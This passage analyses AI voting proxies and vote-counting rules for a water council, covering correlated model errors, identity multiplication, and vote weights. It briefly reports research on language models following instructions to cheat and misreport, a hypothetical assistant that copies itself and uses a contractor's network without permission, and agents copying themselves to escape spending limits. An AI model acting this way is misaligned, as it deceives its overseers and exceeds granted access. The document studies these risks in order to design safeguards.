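A proxy's fidelity is how closely its votes match what its principal would have chosen. Fulay and colleagues cite research in which language models accurately predicted people's votes on new policy statements from their votes on earlier ones. Other research they cite found that models predicted majority groups better than minority groups and sometimes caricatured people. Long interviews with each person improved accuracy and reduced the bias, so higher fidelity takes more of the time that the principal wanted to save by delegating.

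High overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy for a minority of users. If a system votes correctly 90% of the time for nine tenths of its users and 60% of the time for the rest, its overall accuracy is 87%. The company selling it could truthfully advertise that figure even though the system gets two in five of the minority's votes wrong. A body that allows AI proxies should ask for accuracy by group and for the direction of the errors, because errors that all lean towards the majority's view don't cancel across thousands of proxies as random errors tend to.

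The measure of accuracy also has to fit the system's purpose. *DAO-AI* (2025) compares an AI system's votes with those of the majority of tokens and the majority of voters. Those are sensible tests for a system meant to speak for a whole DAO, but a proxy for someone who usually dissents ought to score poorly on both.

#### What people tell their proxies

Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, ask how much people would choose to tell a proxy. Their model has two people whose preferences are numbers. The AI system starts with a default, μ, which is its idea of what people generally want. If someone's true preference is θ, the proxy on average expresses

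λθ + (1 − λ)μ

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. The joint decision is the average of what the two proxies express. Each person wants a decision close to their own preference, but explaining themselves takes effort.

For example, two members might have to choose a minimum river flow. One wants 60 cubic metres per second and the other wants 50, while the system's default is 40. If both reveal enough to make λ one half, the proxies express 50 and 45, and the decision is 47.5, which is lower than either member wanted. If they had met in person, they would have settled on 55.

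The result is different when their preferences lie on opposite sides of the default. If one wants 50 and the other 30, the proxies express 45 and 35, and the decision is 40, the same as without proxies. Chen and colleagues also find that people on opposite sides reveal more, because each wants to stop the other from pulling the decision away, while people on the same side rely on each other to do the explaining. Proxies may therefore serve a group worst when its members broadly agree and the system's default lies to one side of their preferences.

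The model assumes that full disclosure is infinitely burdensome, so it follows almost directly that nobody reveals everything. The comparison between proxies and direct voting is more useful to a designer. Proxies never fit the two people's combined preferences better than direct participation does, but they can still be worth using when attending in person is burdensome enough. Because the model has only two people and one issue, a designer can use it to identify what to look for in a real council, but not to predict how large the effect will be.

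#### Faithful to the principal, dishonest with everyone else

A proxy that does exactly what its principal wants can still harm the body it votes in. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2025. Participants earned more by reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could delegate the reporting by setting a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them cheat without telling it to lie, fewer than one in five stayed honest.

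Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions for language models and for human agents. The models were far more likely than the humans to follow instructions that plainly told them to cheat. Specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

Reporting dice rolls is more like filing a water-use return than casting a vote. But members of a water council do both, and an association could easily let one system handle the two together. A goal such as "get us as much water as possible" could lead the system to report false figures even if nobody asked it to. The mandate should therefore give exact rules for factual reports, and the association's chair should sign each report.

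### Many principals, one model

AI proxies could reverse the concentration of voting power seen in DAOs, because everyone could have their own proxy instead of sharing a famous delegate. Formally, 101 people with 101 proxies still have 101 separate votes, but if the same model runs all the proxies, it may make the same mistake for everyone.

Statisticians measure this with the effective number of independent votes:

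n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of votes and r is the average correlation between them, from 0 for independent votes to 1 for identical ones. The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of these n votes. With 101 votes and a correlation of 0.1, that number is 101/11, or about nine. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority among nine independent voters is right about 62% of the time, compared with 84% among 101. The 62% is a rough guide, since the formula matches how much the average varies rather than how accurate the votes are. More proxies would hardly help, because at that correlation the effective number of votes can't exceed ten.

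Using models from different companies should lower the correlation, but perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The 60% is not the r in the formula, because it leaves out the questions that at least one model got right. Newer models may also behave differently. Still, a body that uses models from five suppliers shouldn't assume that their votes are independent.

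The water council is small enough for one model to control it. If the town and the three associations all use the same model as their proxy and give it full discretion, it controls 5 of the 9 votes, enough to decide every proposal however the company votes. Each of the four members may have made a sensible choice on its own, without any of them agreeing to put one system in charge of the river.

The model has this power only over votes it is free to decide. If all four members gave it instructions that settled every question, it would only deliver their votes. The model also loses this power if any one of the four takes its vote back. If an association with a single vote does so, the model has 4 votes, the company 4 and the association 1. Any two of them can then pass a proposal, so all three have equal power. The council should therefore require members to disclose which model their proxy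 uses and which votes it may decide by itself.

### Stronger proxies for richer principals

The company can afford a better model than a farmers' association can, and it can run more copies for longer on each proposal. One objection is that if members vote through AI proxies, the richest will get the best representation, and giving everyone a proxy will only disguise this inequality.

Rich members have always hired better lawyers, but even the best lawyer is human, and an association sometimes finds one nearly as good. The gap between a cheap AI system and an expensive one has no such natural limit. However, a stronger proxy doesn't get more votes, so the company's proxy casts 4 votes no matter how capable it is.

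A better proxy can still help its principal. Suppose the member who wants a river flow of 50 can afford a system that reflects 90% of its preference, while the member who wants 30 can afford only one that reflects 50%. With a default of 40, the proxies express 49 and 35, and the decision moves from 40 to 42. This goes beyond the results of Chen and colleagues, who assume equally good proxies, but it shows that the richer member gains without any bargaining. If the proxies also negotiate, draft amendments and trade support, the advantage could be much larger.

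The council could give every member the same publicly funded system. That would equalise the proxies but bring back the shared-model problem, and the company could still use its own system to prepare. A minimum standard is more practical. The council could pay for each association to have a competent proxy from a supplier the association chooses, and accept that the company's may be better.

The associations could also let their proxies work together. AI systems can exchange information quickly, and all three associations want cheap water. But the associations would first have to agree on what to ask for, whereas the company's systems already serve one owner.

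The most reliable remedy is to limit what a stronger system can win. The water council lets AI proxies vote but not make deals, and a person from each member must negotiate amendments. The council may miss some compromises that the systems would have found. Before relaxing the rule, it could have the company's system and an association's system negotiate over ten old proposals, then swap sides and negotiate again. If the company's system gets better terms whichever side it represents, the rule should stay.

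## Counting members when agents can be multiplied

Each users' association on the water council has one vote, so the number of associations affects the result. Suppose the council admits any association that registers, and the company sets up two of its own. The company then controls 6 of 11 votes and can pass anything by itself, even if the council raises the quota from 5 to 6 so that proposals still need a majority.

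In a multiple-identity attack, someone gains votes or apparent support by creating many identities. It is also called a Sybil attack, after John Douceur's paper *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which argued that a computer network with no central authority to vouch for identities can almost never rule such attacks out. "One member, one vote" has the same weakness, so it works only alongside a second rule for deciding when two members are really the same one.

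Members of all-human bodies seldom notice that they need the second rule, because nobody can quickly produce another adult. The rule matters much more for companies and AI systems, because one controller can multiply them cheaply.

### Thirty-one votes in Newark

The city of Newark, Delaware, used to let companies vote in referendums on borrowing. Each company that owned property in the city had one vote, however many properties it owned. In June 2018 the city asked voters for permission to borrow $27.6 million for a stormwater pond, a park and other projects. *Newark asks state to eliminate LLC voting rights from city charter* (Shannon, 2019) reports that the general counsel of one developer cast 31 votes. A second press account, *Only person with ‘heartbeat,’ not companies, should vote in Newark elections* (2019), describes 31 limited liability companies (LLCs) that owned 31 parcels of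 land.

More than a dozen people voted more than once, and Shannon's figures for six developers add up to 74 votes. The rules allowed this. The developers often set up a separate LLC for each project to limit their liability, and had not created the companies to win a referendum. A developer who owned the same 31 parcels through one company would have had one vote.

The extra votes did not change the outcome. In the results certified by the City of Newark, the closest of the four questions passed by 1,471 votes to 702. The results also include about 117 votes per question in a group labelled "NR", presumably non-residents. That group rejected the fourth question, which all six of the city's districts approved. If the developers' 74 votes are in that group, they make up most of it, and they could have decided a closer referendum.

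In March 2019 the city council voted unanimously to ask the state for a new rule, which came that July in the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend the Charter of the City of Newark*. The act gives each natural person a single vote, even if they live in the city and also own several properties there. Non-residents who own property in their own names kept their vote. The new rule is easy to apply, but someone who lives elsewhere and owns one house through an LLC lost the only vote they had.

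Fenwick Island, a beach town in Delaware, still lets companies and trusts vote under a principle of "one person/entity, one vote". As of October 2025, 214 such entities made up 12% of its registered voters, according to WHYY's *‘The stuff of science fiction’*. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued, arguing that the entities' votes dilute people's votes. A state judge dismissed the case in May 2026. In *American Civil Liberties Union of Delaware v. The Town of Fenwick Island*, Karsnitz (2026) found that every vote in the town counts the same and noted that the ACLU had not alleged that the entities vote as a bloc.

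The ACLU of Delaware says entities cast more votes in 2024 than the margin between a winner and the leading loser. Those votes could have changed the result only if enough of them favoured the same candidate, so it matters how many people control the 214 entities. The mayor told Bloomberg Law's *Science Fiction Come to Life* that most are family trusts or small businesses. If each belongs to a different family, the town has many owners who use trusts. If a few people control most of them, the town has Newark's problem, and the charter provisions that Karsnitz quotes don't stop one person from voting for several entities.

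Delaware legislators may settle whether corporations can vote. In June 2026 they approved a constitutional amendment that would let only individuals vote, but the next General Assembly must also approve it, according to CoastTV's *Delaware Supreme Court pauses Fenwick Island corporate voting lawsuit*. The state's Supreme Court has paused the ACLU's appeal in the meantime, as Bouthier (2026) also reports in *Delaware Supreme Court pauses appeal on corporations voting*.

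### Mass comments in public consultations

When a regulator consults the public, thousands of comments on one side can look like a majority, even though the consultation isn't a vote. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. One comment supporting the repeal was in the name of a person who had been dead for seven years, according to beSpacific's *Fake Comments*.

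Both sides of the net neutrality debate had fake support. Large broadband companies paid marketing firms more than $4 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). That is roughly 50 cents per comment. The attorney general found no evidence that the companies knew about the fraud. One college student apparently submitted about 7.7 million comments opposing repeal, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

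Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* reports that three marketing firms faced $4.4 million in penalties and repayments. This is close to what the industry had spent on the campaign, so it is a weak deterrent if investigators catch only some of the firms that submit fake comments. It is harder to establish whether the comments affected the decision, because the FCC's chairman already supported repeal.

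A newer case involves AI. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in Southern California, voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas appliances. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, a number its spokesperson told Canary Media was unusually high. A Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology traced the comments to CiviClick, an advocacy platform that advertises its use of AI. When district staff contacted a sample of the supposed authors, at least three said they had not written the comments, according to a statement from campaigners published by CleanTechnica (2026). State lawmakers have since asked for an investigation, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

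Three denials prove that some of the 20,000 comments were false, but not how many. Some residents may have knowingly sent letters that software wrote for them, and those comments would be genuine. Planning Magazine treats the emails as having swayed the board, but the Los Angeles Times says only that they may have. Two members would have had to change their votes for the rules to pass.

Even genuine comments can overwhelm a regulator. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* that the effort of writing comments used to limit their number to what staff could read. AI removes that limit, and the more comments others send, the more each person has to send to be noticed. Agencies can use AI to sort comments, but sorting errors then affect who gets heard.

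A regulator can avoid much of this by using comments to collect arguments, since an argument is no stronger when 20,000 people repeat it. If it also wants to know how many residents agree, it can survey a random sample of them. Inventing identities doesn't help in a survey, because the regulator chooses whom to ask.

### Voting without identity checks

If a voting rule made extra identities useless, a body would not need to check whether each voter was a distinct member. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2008), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer worked out what such a rule would look like. He required that it treat all voters alike and all options alike, and that nobody ever gain by casting extra votes or by not voting.

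Only one family of rules meets these conditions. With some fixed probability, each rule picks an option at random, regardless of the votes. Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one, that option wins. If voters disagree, a fair coin flip decides between the two.

The rule is most responsive to voters when the fixed probability is zero, but even then it is too unresponsive for any council to accept. If 10,000 people vote yes and one votes no, the result is a coin toss. If everyone ranks three options in the same order, their favourite wins only two times in three, because the draw leaves it out one time in three.

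The result assumes that extra votes are free. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (2008), Liad Wagman and Conitzer studied choices between two options when each extra vote has a cost. They found a rule under which nobody gains by voting twice and the majority almost always wins in a large electorate. The results are much worse if voters can share the cost of extra votes. Fees and paperwork may therefore protect a body from individuals better than from organised groups, and they offer little protection when a copy of an AI system costs almost nothing.

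Some bodies avoid the problem by counting something that is harder to multiply than registrations, such as tokens in a DAO or, for company voters in the City of London, staff. If someone with resources x gets f(x) votes, splitting never pays as long as

f(x) + f(y) ≤ f(x + y)

for any x and y. "One token, one vote" meets this condition, since 100 tokens carry 100 votes whether they are in one account or fifty. But it also lets a few large holders dominate, as they do in most DAOs.

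Quadratic voting is meant to limit large holders while still letting people show how strongly they feel. Each member gets a budget of credits, and casting v votes on a proposal uses v² credits, so ten votes use 100. Each further vote uses more credits than the last, so a member who cares twice as much about a proposal will cast about twice as many votes. A member can get around the limit by splitting into ten identities that cast one vote each, which uses only 10 credits in total.

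| Identities | Credits for each | Votes for each | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 25 | 4 | 2 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Under quadratic voting, a member who splits the same credits evenly among k identities gets √k times as many votes. Splitting 100 credits among 100 identities gives the member one vote per credit, which removes the limit on large holders. The problem is worse if the body gives every new identity its own 100 credits, because four identities then have 40 votes instead of 20. Quadratic voting is therefore safe only in a body that can already tell its members apart.

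### Finding out who is separate

For companies, the first step is a register of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. A clerk in Newark could have used one to check whether the same people owned all 31 LLCs. But the British register lists shareholders with more than 25%, so four equal partners might all be missing from it. Owners can also conceal themselves by having a friend hold the shares in name only. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to the federal register, so that register would now be little help in a case like Newark's.

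Knowing who owns the companies doesn't reduce their votes, so the body also needs a rule that counts all members with the same controller as one. Britain's takeover rules similarly treat investors who cooperate to gain control of a company as a single holder. Counting by controller would have reduced the developer's 31 votes to one without taking the vote away from small companies.

The difficulty is defining control. The three users' associations often vote together because they all want cheap water, and merging them for that would be unfair. A lender may have strong influence over a member without any formal power to direct its vote. The clearest test is whether someone can instruct or replace the person who casts the vote. This test will miss some informal influence, but a member can prove that it passes much more easily than it could with a vaguer test of independence.

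When the members are people, a body can ask for personhood credentials. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues (2024) describe these in *Personhood Credentials* as digital proof that the holder is a real person, without revealing who. An issuer gives each person at most one, after a check that AI systems cannot pass, such as appearing in person. Websites cannot link a holder's activity across sites. Such credentials would have limited the college student to one comment.

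A credential shows that a person is behind a vote, but not who made the decision. Its holder could sell it or let an AI system use it, and anonymity makes this harder to detect. One person could get credentials from several issuers if the issuers don't coordinate, and people who can't reach an issuer may be unable to vote. Credentials also don't help the water council count its members, since all five are organisations.

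It may also be unclear how many AI systems there are. In *How to Count AIs* (March 2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models, and together they use a defence contractor's network without permission. The original and its copies could be one agent or eighteen, and some of the other systems may have disappeared by the time anyone investigates.

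The three scholars distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties each of an AI system's actions to a human principal, much as banks must know whose money they are moving. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can reward or punish the right one. They propose doing both through an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could own property and be sued, and each of its actions would need a secure digital certificate to have legal effect.

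The certificate would lead back to the human owners, which provides thin identity. Thick identity is less certain. The scholars expect the AI systems that manage an A-corp's money to share control only with systems that have the same goals, so each A-corp would become one coherent agent. Nobody has yet tested this prediction.

A-corps could also bring back Newark's problem for a body that counts votes. One person could own 31 of them, each with a valid certificate and possibly different goals. The body should therefore count by thin identity and treat all 31 as one member. Thick identity is more useful for checking that a system voting next year is still the one the body approved.

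### Votes for copies

The remedies so far assume that copies have no claim to votes of their own. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider a case in which they might. If some digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers, had interests that mattered as much as a person's, they might deserve a vote. So might each copy, because it would be a separate individual rather than a false name. But 1,000 such minds that doubled in number every day would outnumber a million people in ten days. A democracy that included them could not keep both equal votes and unlimited copying.

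A community could require a permit for each new copy that will vote. This keeps votes equal, but whoever issues the permits can shape the electorate. It could also divide the original's vote, which removes the political advantage of copying. If a mind made three copies, each of the four would have a quarter of a vote. However, human parents keep their full vote when they have children, and a copy that has lived apart for twenty years may have little in common with the original.

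A waiting period before copies can vote would give them time to develop their own views, as children do, but a patient group could make a million copies now and collect the votes later. Reserving a fixed share of seats for digital minds would stop them from outvoting humans, though each digital mind's vote would count for less as their numbers grew.

Dividing one vote among all copies of an agent is the safest place to start, because a society can increase each copy's share later but would struggle to take votes back from a million new voters. No decision-making body faces this choice yet, since nobody has shown that any current AI system has a moral claim to a vote.

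### A counting rule

The water council could adopt a rule with five parts:

1. Before its first vote, each member names everyone who can instruct, replace or alter whoever casts its vote, and it reports any change before the next meeting.
2. Members with the same controller count as one member, with the votes of whichever of them has the most. A controller that is itself a member belongs to the group.
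3. An AI system never adds a member. Any vote it casts belongs to its principal, however many copies are running.
4. A new member cannot vote until the next annual meeting.
5. Any member may challenge another's declaration. The chair announces the result with and without the disputed grouping, and an outside auditor rules on the challenge only if the two results differ.

The fifth part stops members from using challenges to delay every vote and saves the council from investigating disputes that make no difference. The waiting period gives everyone time to look into new members before they can affect a decision.

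If the company can appoint the chairs of its two new associations, it and those associations count as one member with 4 votes. The council then returns to 9 votes and a quota of 5. The three original associations remain separate members even if their proxies use the same AI model, because each can take its vote back from its proxy.

A pumping firm owned equally by the company and the town would be harder to classify. Neither owner can direct it alone, so the second part of the rule doesn't cover it. But both owners already vote, and the firm represents nobody else, so the council should refuse it a seat.

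The rule would also miss a genuine association whose members choose their own chair but follow the company's lead because the company pays their fees. If the association voted with the company on all of the last 40 proposals, the council would have good reason to ask who funds it. Agreement alone wouldn't justify taking away the association's vote, since its farmers might want what the company wants.

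## Setting vote weights, ceilings and majorities

Even when the water council counts its members correctly, the company's 4 votes out of 9 give it 64% of the power on the Banzhaf index, which measures how often a member's vote decides the result. The council can reduce that power by changing how many votes a large member gets, how many of those it may cast, how many votes a proposal needs to pass, or which groups have to agree. Organisations have tried all of these limits on members that are richer or more populous than the rest.

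### Votes that rise more slowly than size

The City of London, the capital's historic financial district, has about 8,600 residents and 600,000 workers, according to Democracy Club (2024). Because workers so outnumber residents, firms there appoint voters for local council elections. The *City of London (Ward Elections) Act 2002* gives a firm one voter for every 5 workers up to 50, and one more for every 50 workers above that.

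| Workers | Voters | Workers per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 50 | 10 | 5 |
| 150 | 12 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 34 |
| 10,000 | 209 | 48 |

This scale is degressive, meaning that votes rise more slowly than size. The largest firm in the table has 200 times as many workers as the firm with 50, but only 21 times as many voters. The scale does not add deadlock, because the candidate with the most votes still wins.

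The City of London's formula for business voters rewards firms for splitting up. Each separate office appoints its own voters, according to the BBC's *The City*. A firm with 500 workers therefore has 19 voters if they share one building and 100 if they work in ten unconnected offices of 50. Few firms would rent nine more offices to gain 81 voters, but copying an AI system is much easier.

Wright notes in *Limited competition in City of London elections this year* that the appointed voters also cast their ballots as individuals. A bank with 209 voters therefore can't count on them all to back the same candidate, but 209 copies of one AI system probably would. A degressive scale designed for people therefore gives software too much voting weight.

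Business voters make up about two thirds of the City's electorate, but many seats have had only one candidate. A firm's voters have no influence in an uncontested seat, so a firm that wants something has more reason to approach the council directly. People also still disagree about who should be on the scale. City Matters' *Central London residents warn against giving them less of a say* reports that a council committee asked for options to reform the electorate, partly because some start-ups cannot vote, and that residents objected.

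### The square-root rule

The City's scale is a political compromise, but Lionel Penrose derived one in 1946 from the aim of giving every citizen equal influence. Suppose each country's citizens vote on a question and its delegate then casts the country's vote in an international council. If N citizens each toss a fair coin, the chance that one of them is pivotal in the national vote is about

√(2 / (πN))

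This chance is about 0.08% in a country of one million people and 0.02% in a country of 16 million. A citizen's influence on the council is that chance multiplied by the chance that the country is pivotal there. To give citizens equal influence, the country with 16 times the population needs 4 times the chance of being pivotal, so a country's power should rise with the square root of its population.

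Penrose's rule is about voting power, which the number of votes only roughly determines. If the water council replaced each member's votes with their square root, the company would have 2 votes, the town 1.41 and each association 1. Under a simple majority, the company and the town would then have exactly the same power, 29% each, because each could pass a proposal with the support of the other or of two associations.

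In 2007, Poland proposed weighting votes in the Council of the European Union by the square root of each state's population. The proposal used work by two Polish scientists, Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski, who had found that with a quota of about 62%, each state's power would come close to its share of the votes. Germany would have had about a tenth of the votes, compared with about a sixth if votes were proportional to population. The other governments did not adopt the plan. A large member has the most leverage before it agrees to the rules, so a limit that is fair in theory may fail at that stage.

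The coin-toss assumption is also doubtful. Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi (2004) found that constituency size makes less difference to how close real elections are than coin tosses would predict. If so, the square-root rule gives large countries too little weight. For an AI system, the derivation fails altogether. A system that represents nobody has no N, and if one model decides how to vote for a million clients, the clients hold no internal vote in which any of them could be pivotal.

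### Ceilings on one holder's votes

Early company charters often gave larger shareholders fewer votes per share and also capped the number of votes anyone could cast. Under the 1791 charter of the First Bank of the United States, a holder of 100 shares had 20 votes, and nobody could cast more than 30. Alexander Hamilton, who designed the bank, thought that one vote per share would let a few large holders take control, while one vote per person would give large holders too little influence.

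Shareholders could evade a ceiling on votes by lending shares to friends. In the English East India Company, a shareholder needed £500 of stock to vote and had only one vote however much more they owned. In the 1760s rival factions split large holdings into £500 lots before important meetings, until Parliament required shareholders to own their stock for six months before voting it. The waiting period made splitting slower and riskier, since a friend might keep the shares.

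A German law of 1960 set a stricter ceiling for Volkswagen. No shareholder could cast more than 20% of the votes, however many shares it owned. The law also raised the majority needed for major decisions from the usual 75% to more than 80%, so the state of Lower Saxony, which owned about a fifth of the company, could block them alone.

The European Court of Justice ruled against these provisions in 2007 because together they discouraged investors from buying stakes they could not fully use. Germany repealed the ceiling but kept the 80% threshold, and in 2013 the court found that this complied with its judgment. Porsche's holding company now has just over half the votes, but Lower Saxony can still block major decisions. A designer needs to examine ceilings and thresholds together, because here the ceiling restrained the largest holder while the threshold gives a smaller one a veto.

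A ceiling on a member's votes adds little deadlock if the quota is a share of the votes that members may actually cast. Its main drawback is that the capped member has less reason to invest or stay. That member may also use contracts or private pressure to seek what it can no longer win by voting.

### Chambers and double majorities

A body can keep a large member's votes unchanged but require other groups to agree as well. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies timber from responsibly managed forests, divides its members into economic, environmental and social chambers. Each chamber has a third of the votes, so the environmental chamber's share doesn't shrink when more timber companies join. Within each chamber, votes are split equally between members from richer and poorer countries. A motion needs a majority in every chamber.

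The FSC's rule gives every chamber a veto, so a reform is hard to pass if any chamber dislikes it. Greenpeace International left in 2018 because it thought FSC certification no longer protected forests reliably. The chambers exist partly to guarantee groups like Greenpeace a voice, but its departure suggests that a guaranteed share of votes is not enough to retain a member that repeatedly fails to get the changes it wants.

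The Council of the European Union passes most proposals by a double majority. At least 55% of member states, which is 15 of the 27, must vote in favour, and those states must contain at least 65% of the EU's population. This prevents either a few large states or many small ones from passing a law on their own. A blocking minority must also include at least four states, because Germany, France and Italy together contain more than 35% of the population and could otherwise block a law by themselves.

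#### Donors and implementers at the Global Fund

The Global Fund, which pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, depends on donors for money and on poorer countries to carry out the work. *The Global Fund Board*, published by the Developing Country NGO (DCNGO) Delegation, explains that the board was meant to make these two sides equal. The Global Fund's bylaws (2022) put eight donors, a company representative and a private foundation in one group of ten. The other group has seven developing countries, two NGOs and a representative of people living with the diseases.

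The Global Fund's board first tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a motion needs the support of two thirds of the members present in each of the board's two groups of ten. When everyone attends, that means seven votes in each group, so any four members of one group can block a motion. A proposal with 16 supporters out of 20 fails if ten of them are in one group and six in the other. Under the fund's selection procedure, the same rule applies to the final vote on a new executive director.

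If each member voted by coin toss, a motion would pass about 3% of the time under this rule, compared with about 6% under a single two-thirds majority of the whole board and 41% under a simple majority. Real members negotiate before they vote, so these figures show only how much agreement the rule requires. Members will do much of the bargaining needed to reach that agreement outside the meeting.

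The board can also decide without a vote by treating silence as consent. A motion then passes unless four members of one group object. A motion to refuse funding is harder to stop, because four members of *each* group must object. Garmaise argues in *Casting a Vote Against (Some) Electronic Voting* that the board's email voting is fine for routine matters but works badly for controversial ones, such as refusing to continue a grant. Members may vote without a discussion that would have changed their minds.

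Double majorities are also complicated. The Global Community Engagement and Resilience Fund (GCERF), which supports local work against violent extremism, originally planned to require a majority in each of two similar groups. In GCERF's *Governance Documents Part 1* (2015), its staff proposed starting with a simple majority of the whole board instead, for simplicity.

### Vetoes

A member has a veto if the others cannot reach the quota without it. If the member has w votes, all members together have W, and the quota is q, this happens when

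w > W − q

At the International Monetary Fund, the most important decisions need 85% of the votes, so any member with more than 15% has a veto. The United States has about 16.5%. Members raised the threshold from 80% to 85% in 1978, as the American share was becoming too small for a veto under the old threshold.

In 2010 the IMF's members agreed to double their financial contributions and give emerging economies more votes. The US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015, so it took effect more than five years after the agreement. In the meantime, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa set up their own development bank and reserve fund. They had other reasons, but the delay gave them a good argument that they could not get a fair share of power at the IMF.

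The members who leave because of a veto are therefore likely to be those without one. But a veto gives the largest member a reason to stay, which can be worth the delay if the body needs that member's money. This argument for a veto does not apply to AI systems, because they cannot leave on their own.

### The water council under changed rules

The water council could try to limit the company by raising the quota from 5 to 6, or by cutting the company's votes from 4 to 3. Cutting the votes would leave the quota at 5, which is still a simple majority of the 8 remaining votes.

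With a quota of 6, the company is pivotal whenever the others cast at least 2 yes votes, which happens in 12 of the 16 ways they can vote. The town is pivotal in 4 coalitions and each association in 2, so there are 12 + 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 22 pivotal positions in total. The company's Banzhaf index falls to 12/22, or 55%. But the company gains a veto, because the other four members have only 5 votes between them.

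With 3 votes and a quota of 5, the company is pivotal when the others cast 2, 3 or 4 yes votes, which happens in 11 combinations. The town is pivotal in 5 combinations and each association in 3, so the total is 11 + 5 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 25. The company's index falls to 11/25, or 44%. The other four can still pass a proposal without it.

Another option to compare is a double majority. The company would keep its 4 votes and the quota would stay at 5 of 9, but a proposal would also need support from at least three of the five members.

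| Rule | Company's share of pivotal positions | Combinations that pass, out of 32 | Does the company have a veto? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | 14 of 22 (64%) | 16 | No |
| Quota of 6 | 12 of 22 (55%) | 12 | Yes |
| Company cut to 3 votes | 11 of 25 (44%) | 13 | No |
| Quota of 5, plus three members | 10 of 26 (38%) | 12 | No |

The company's index can fall while it gains a veto because the index combines the power to get a proposal passed with the power to stop one. James Coleman measured the two separately. With a quota of 6, the company needs 2 votes from the others instead of 1, so it has more difficulty passing a proposal. But it can now block any proposal, because all 12 successful combinations include it.

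The value of that veto depends on what happens if the council decides nothing. If the company may pump as much as it likes until the council sets a limit, it can veto every limit and keep pumping indefinitely. If nobody may pump without the council's permission, the company needs decisions as much as anyone, and a quota of 6 is less dangerous. A council that has to accept a high quota can therefore still protect itself by requiring permission to pump.

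Every option makes proposals harder to pass than they are now. Cutting the company's votes adds the least deadlock but gives the company the clearest grievance, which might lead it to challenge the council in court or threaten to close a pumping station. The double majority limits the company more without taking any votes away, but it makes the number of members matter, so the council would also need its counting rule. If the company would accept either, the double majority is the better choice.

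### A bound on AI agents' votes

Xia and colleagues propose a ceiling for AI agents as a class. If AI agents hold w(1), w(2) and so on up to w(k) votes, and all participants together hold W, the body requires that

w(1) + w(2) + … + w(k) ≤ τ × W

where τ is a fraction that the body chooses. The aim is to keep outcomes in line with what the human members want. They assert that no current DAO enforces such a bound. One counterexample would disprove this, but it is plausible, because none of the five AI governance systems they discuss had yet run in a DAO with real stakes.

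To enforce the bound, a DAO has to know which voters are AI agents, but an agent voting from an ordinary account looks much like its owner. Xia and colleagues point out that no current standard guarantees each agent a single identity, and that a DAO's software cannot enforce the bound by itself.

A low τ can also leave AI agents with a lot of power if they vote alike. Suppose 90 people and ten AI agents have one vote each, and a proposal needs 51 votes. If the ten agents all run on the same model and always agree, and each person votes by coin toss, the agents decide the result about 70% of the time with 10% of the votes. If the agents voted independently, each would have no more power than a person.

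Low turnout makes the problem worse. The formula compares the agents' votes with all the votes that exist, but in large DAOs, holders usually vote only about 5% of tokens. If agents hold 10% of the tokens and always vote, while other holders vote 5% of theirs, the agents cast 69% of the votes. The body should therefore apply τ to the votes cast on each proposal.

#### Draft standards for agents' decisions

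Programmers who build on the Ethereum blockchain publish shared standards called ERCs. In October 2026, Ethereum's repository added a draft, ERC-8436, for group decisions by AI agents, people or programs. It covers voting procedures and appeals, and keeps public records of policies, ballots and results, according to *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (EconoTimes, 2026). The article mentions no limit on AI agents' share of the votes, so a group that wants such a ceiling should expect to write it into its own policy. An earlier standard, *ERC-8001* (Bryan, 2025), leaves even the number of approvals needed to others.

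### Choosing what to limit

A body can cap AI votes per agent, per model or per developer. It can also leave them uncapped and require a minimum number of humans in every decisive coalition.

A limit on each agent's votes is the simplest kind of ceiling and the weakest, because an agent can get around it by making copies that each have their own votes. *ERC-8370*, a proposal about agents that spend money, describes the same gap in spending limits. Most of these limits apply to a single account, so an agent can escape its limit by making copies with their own accounts.

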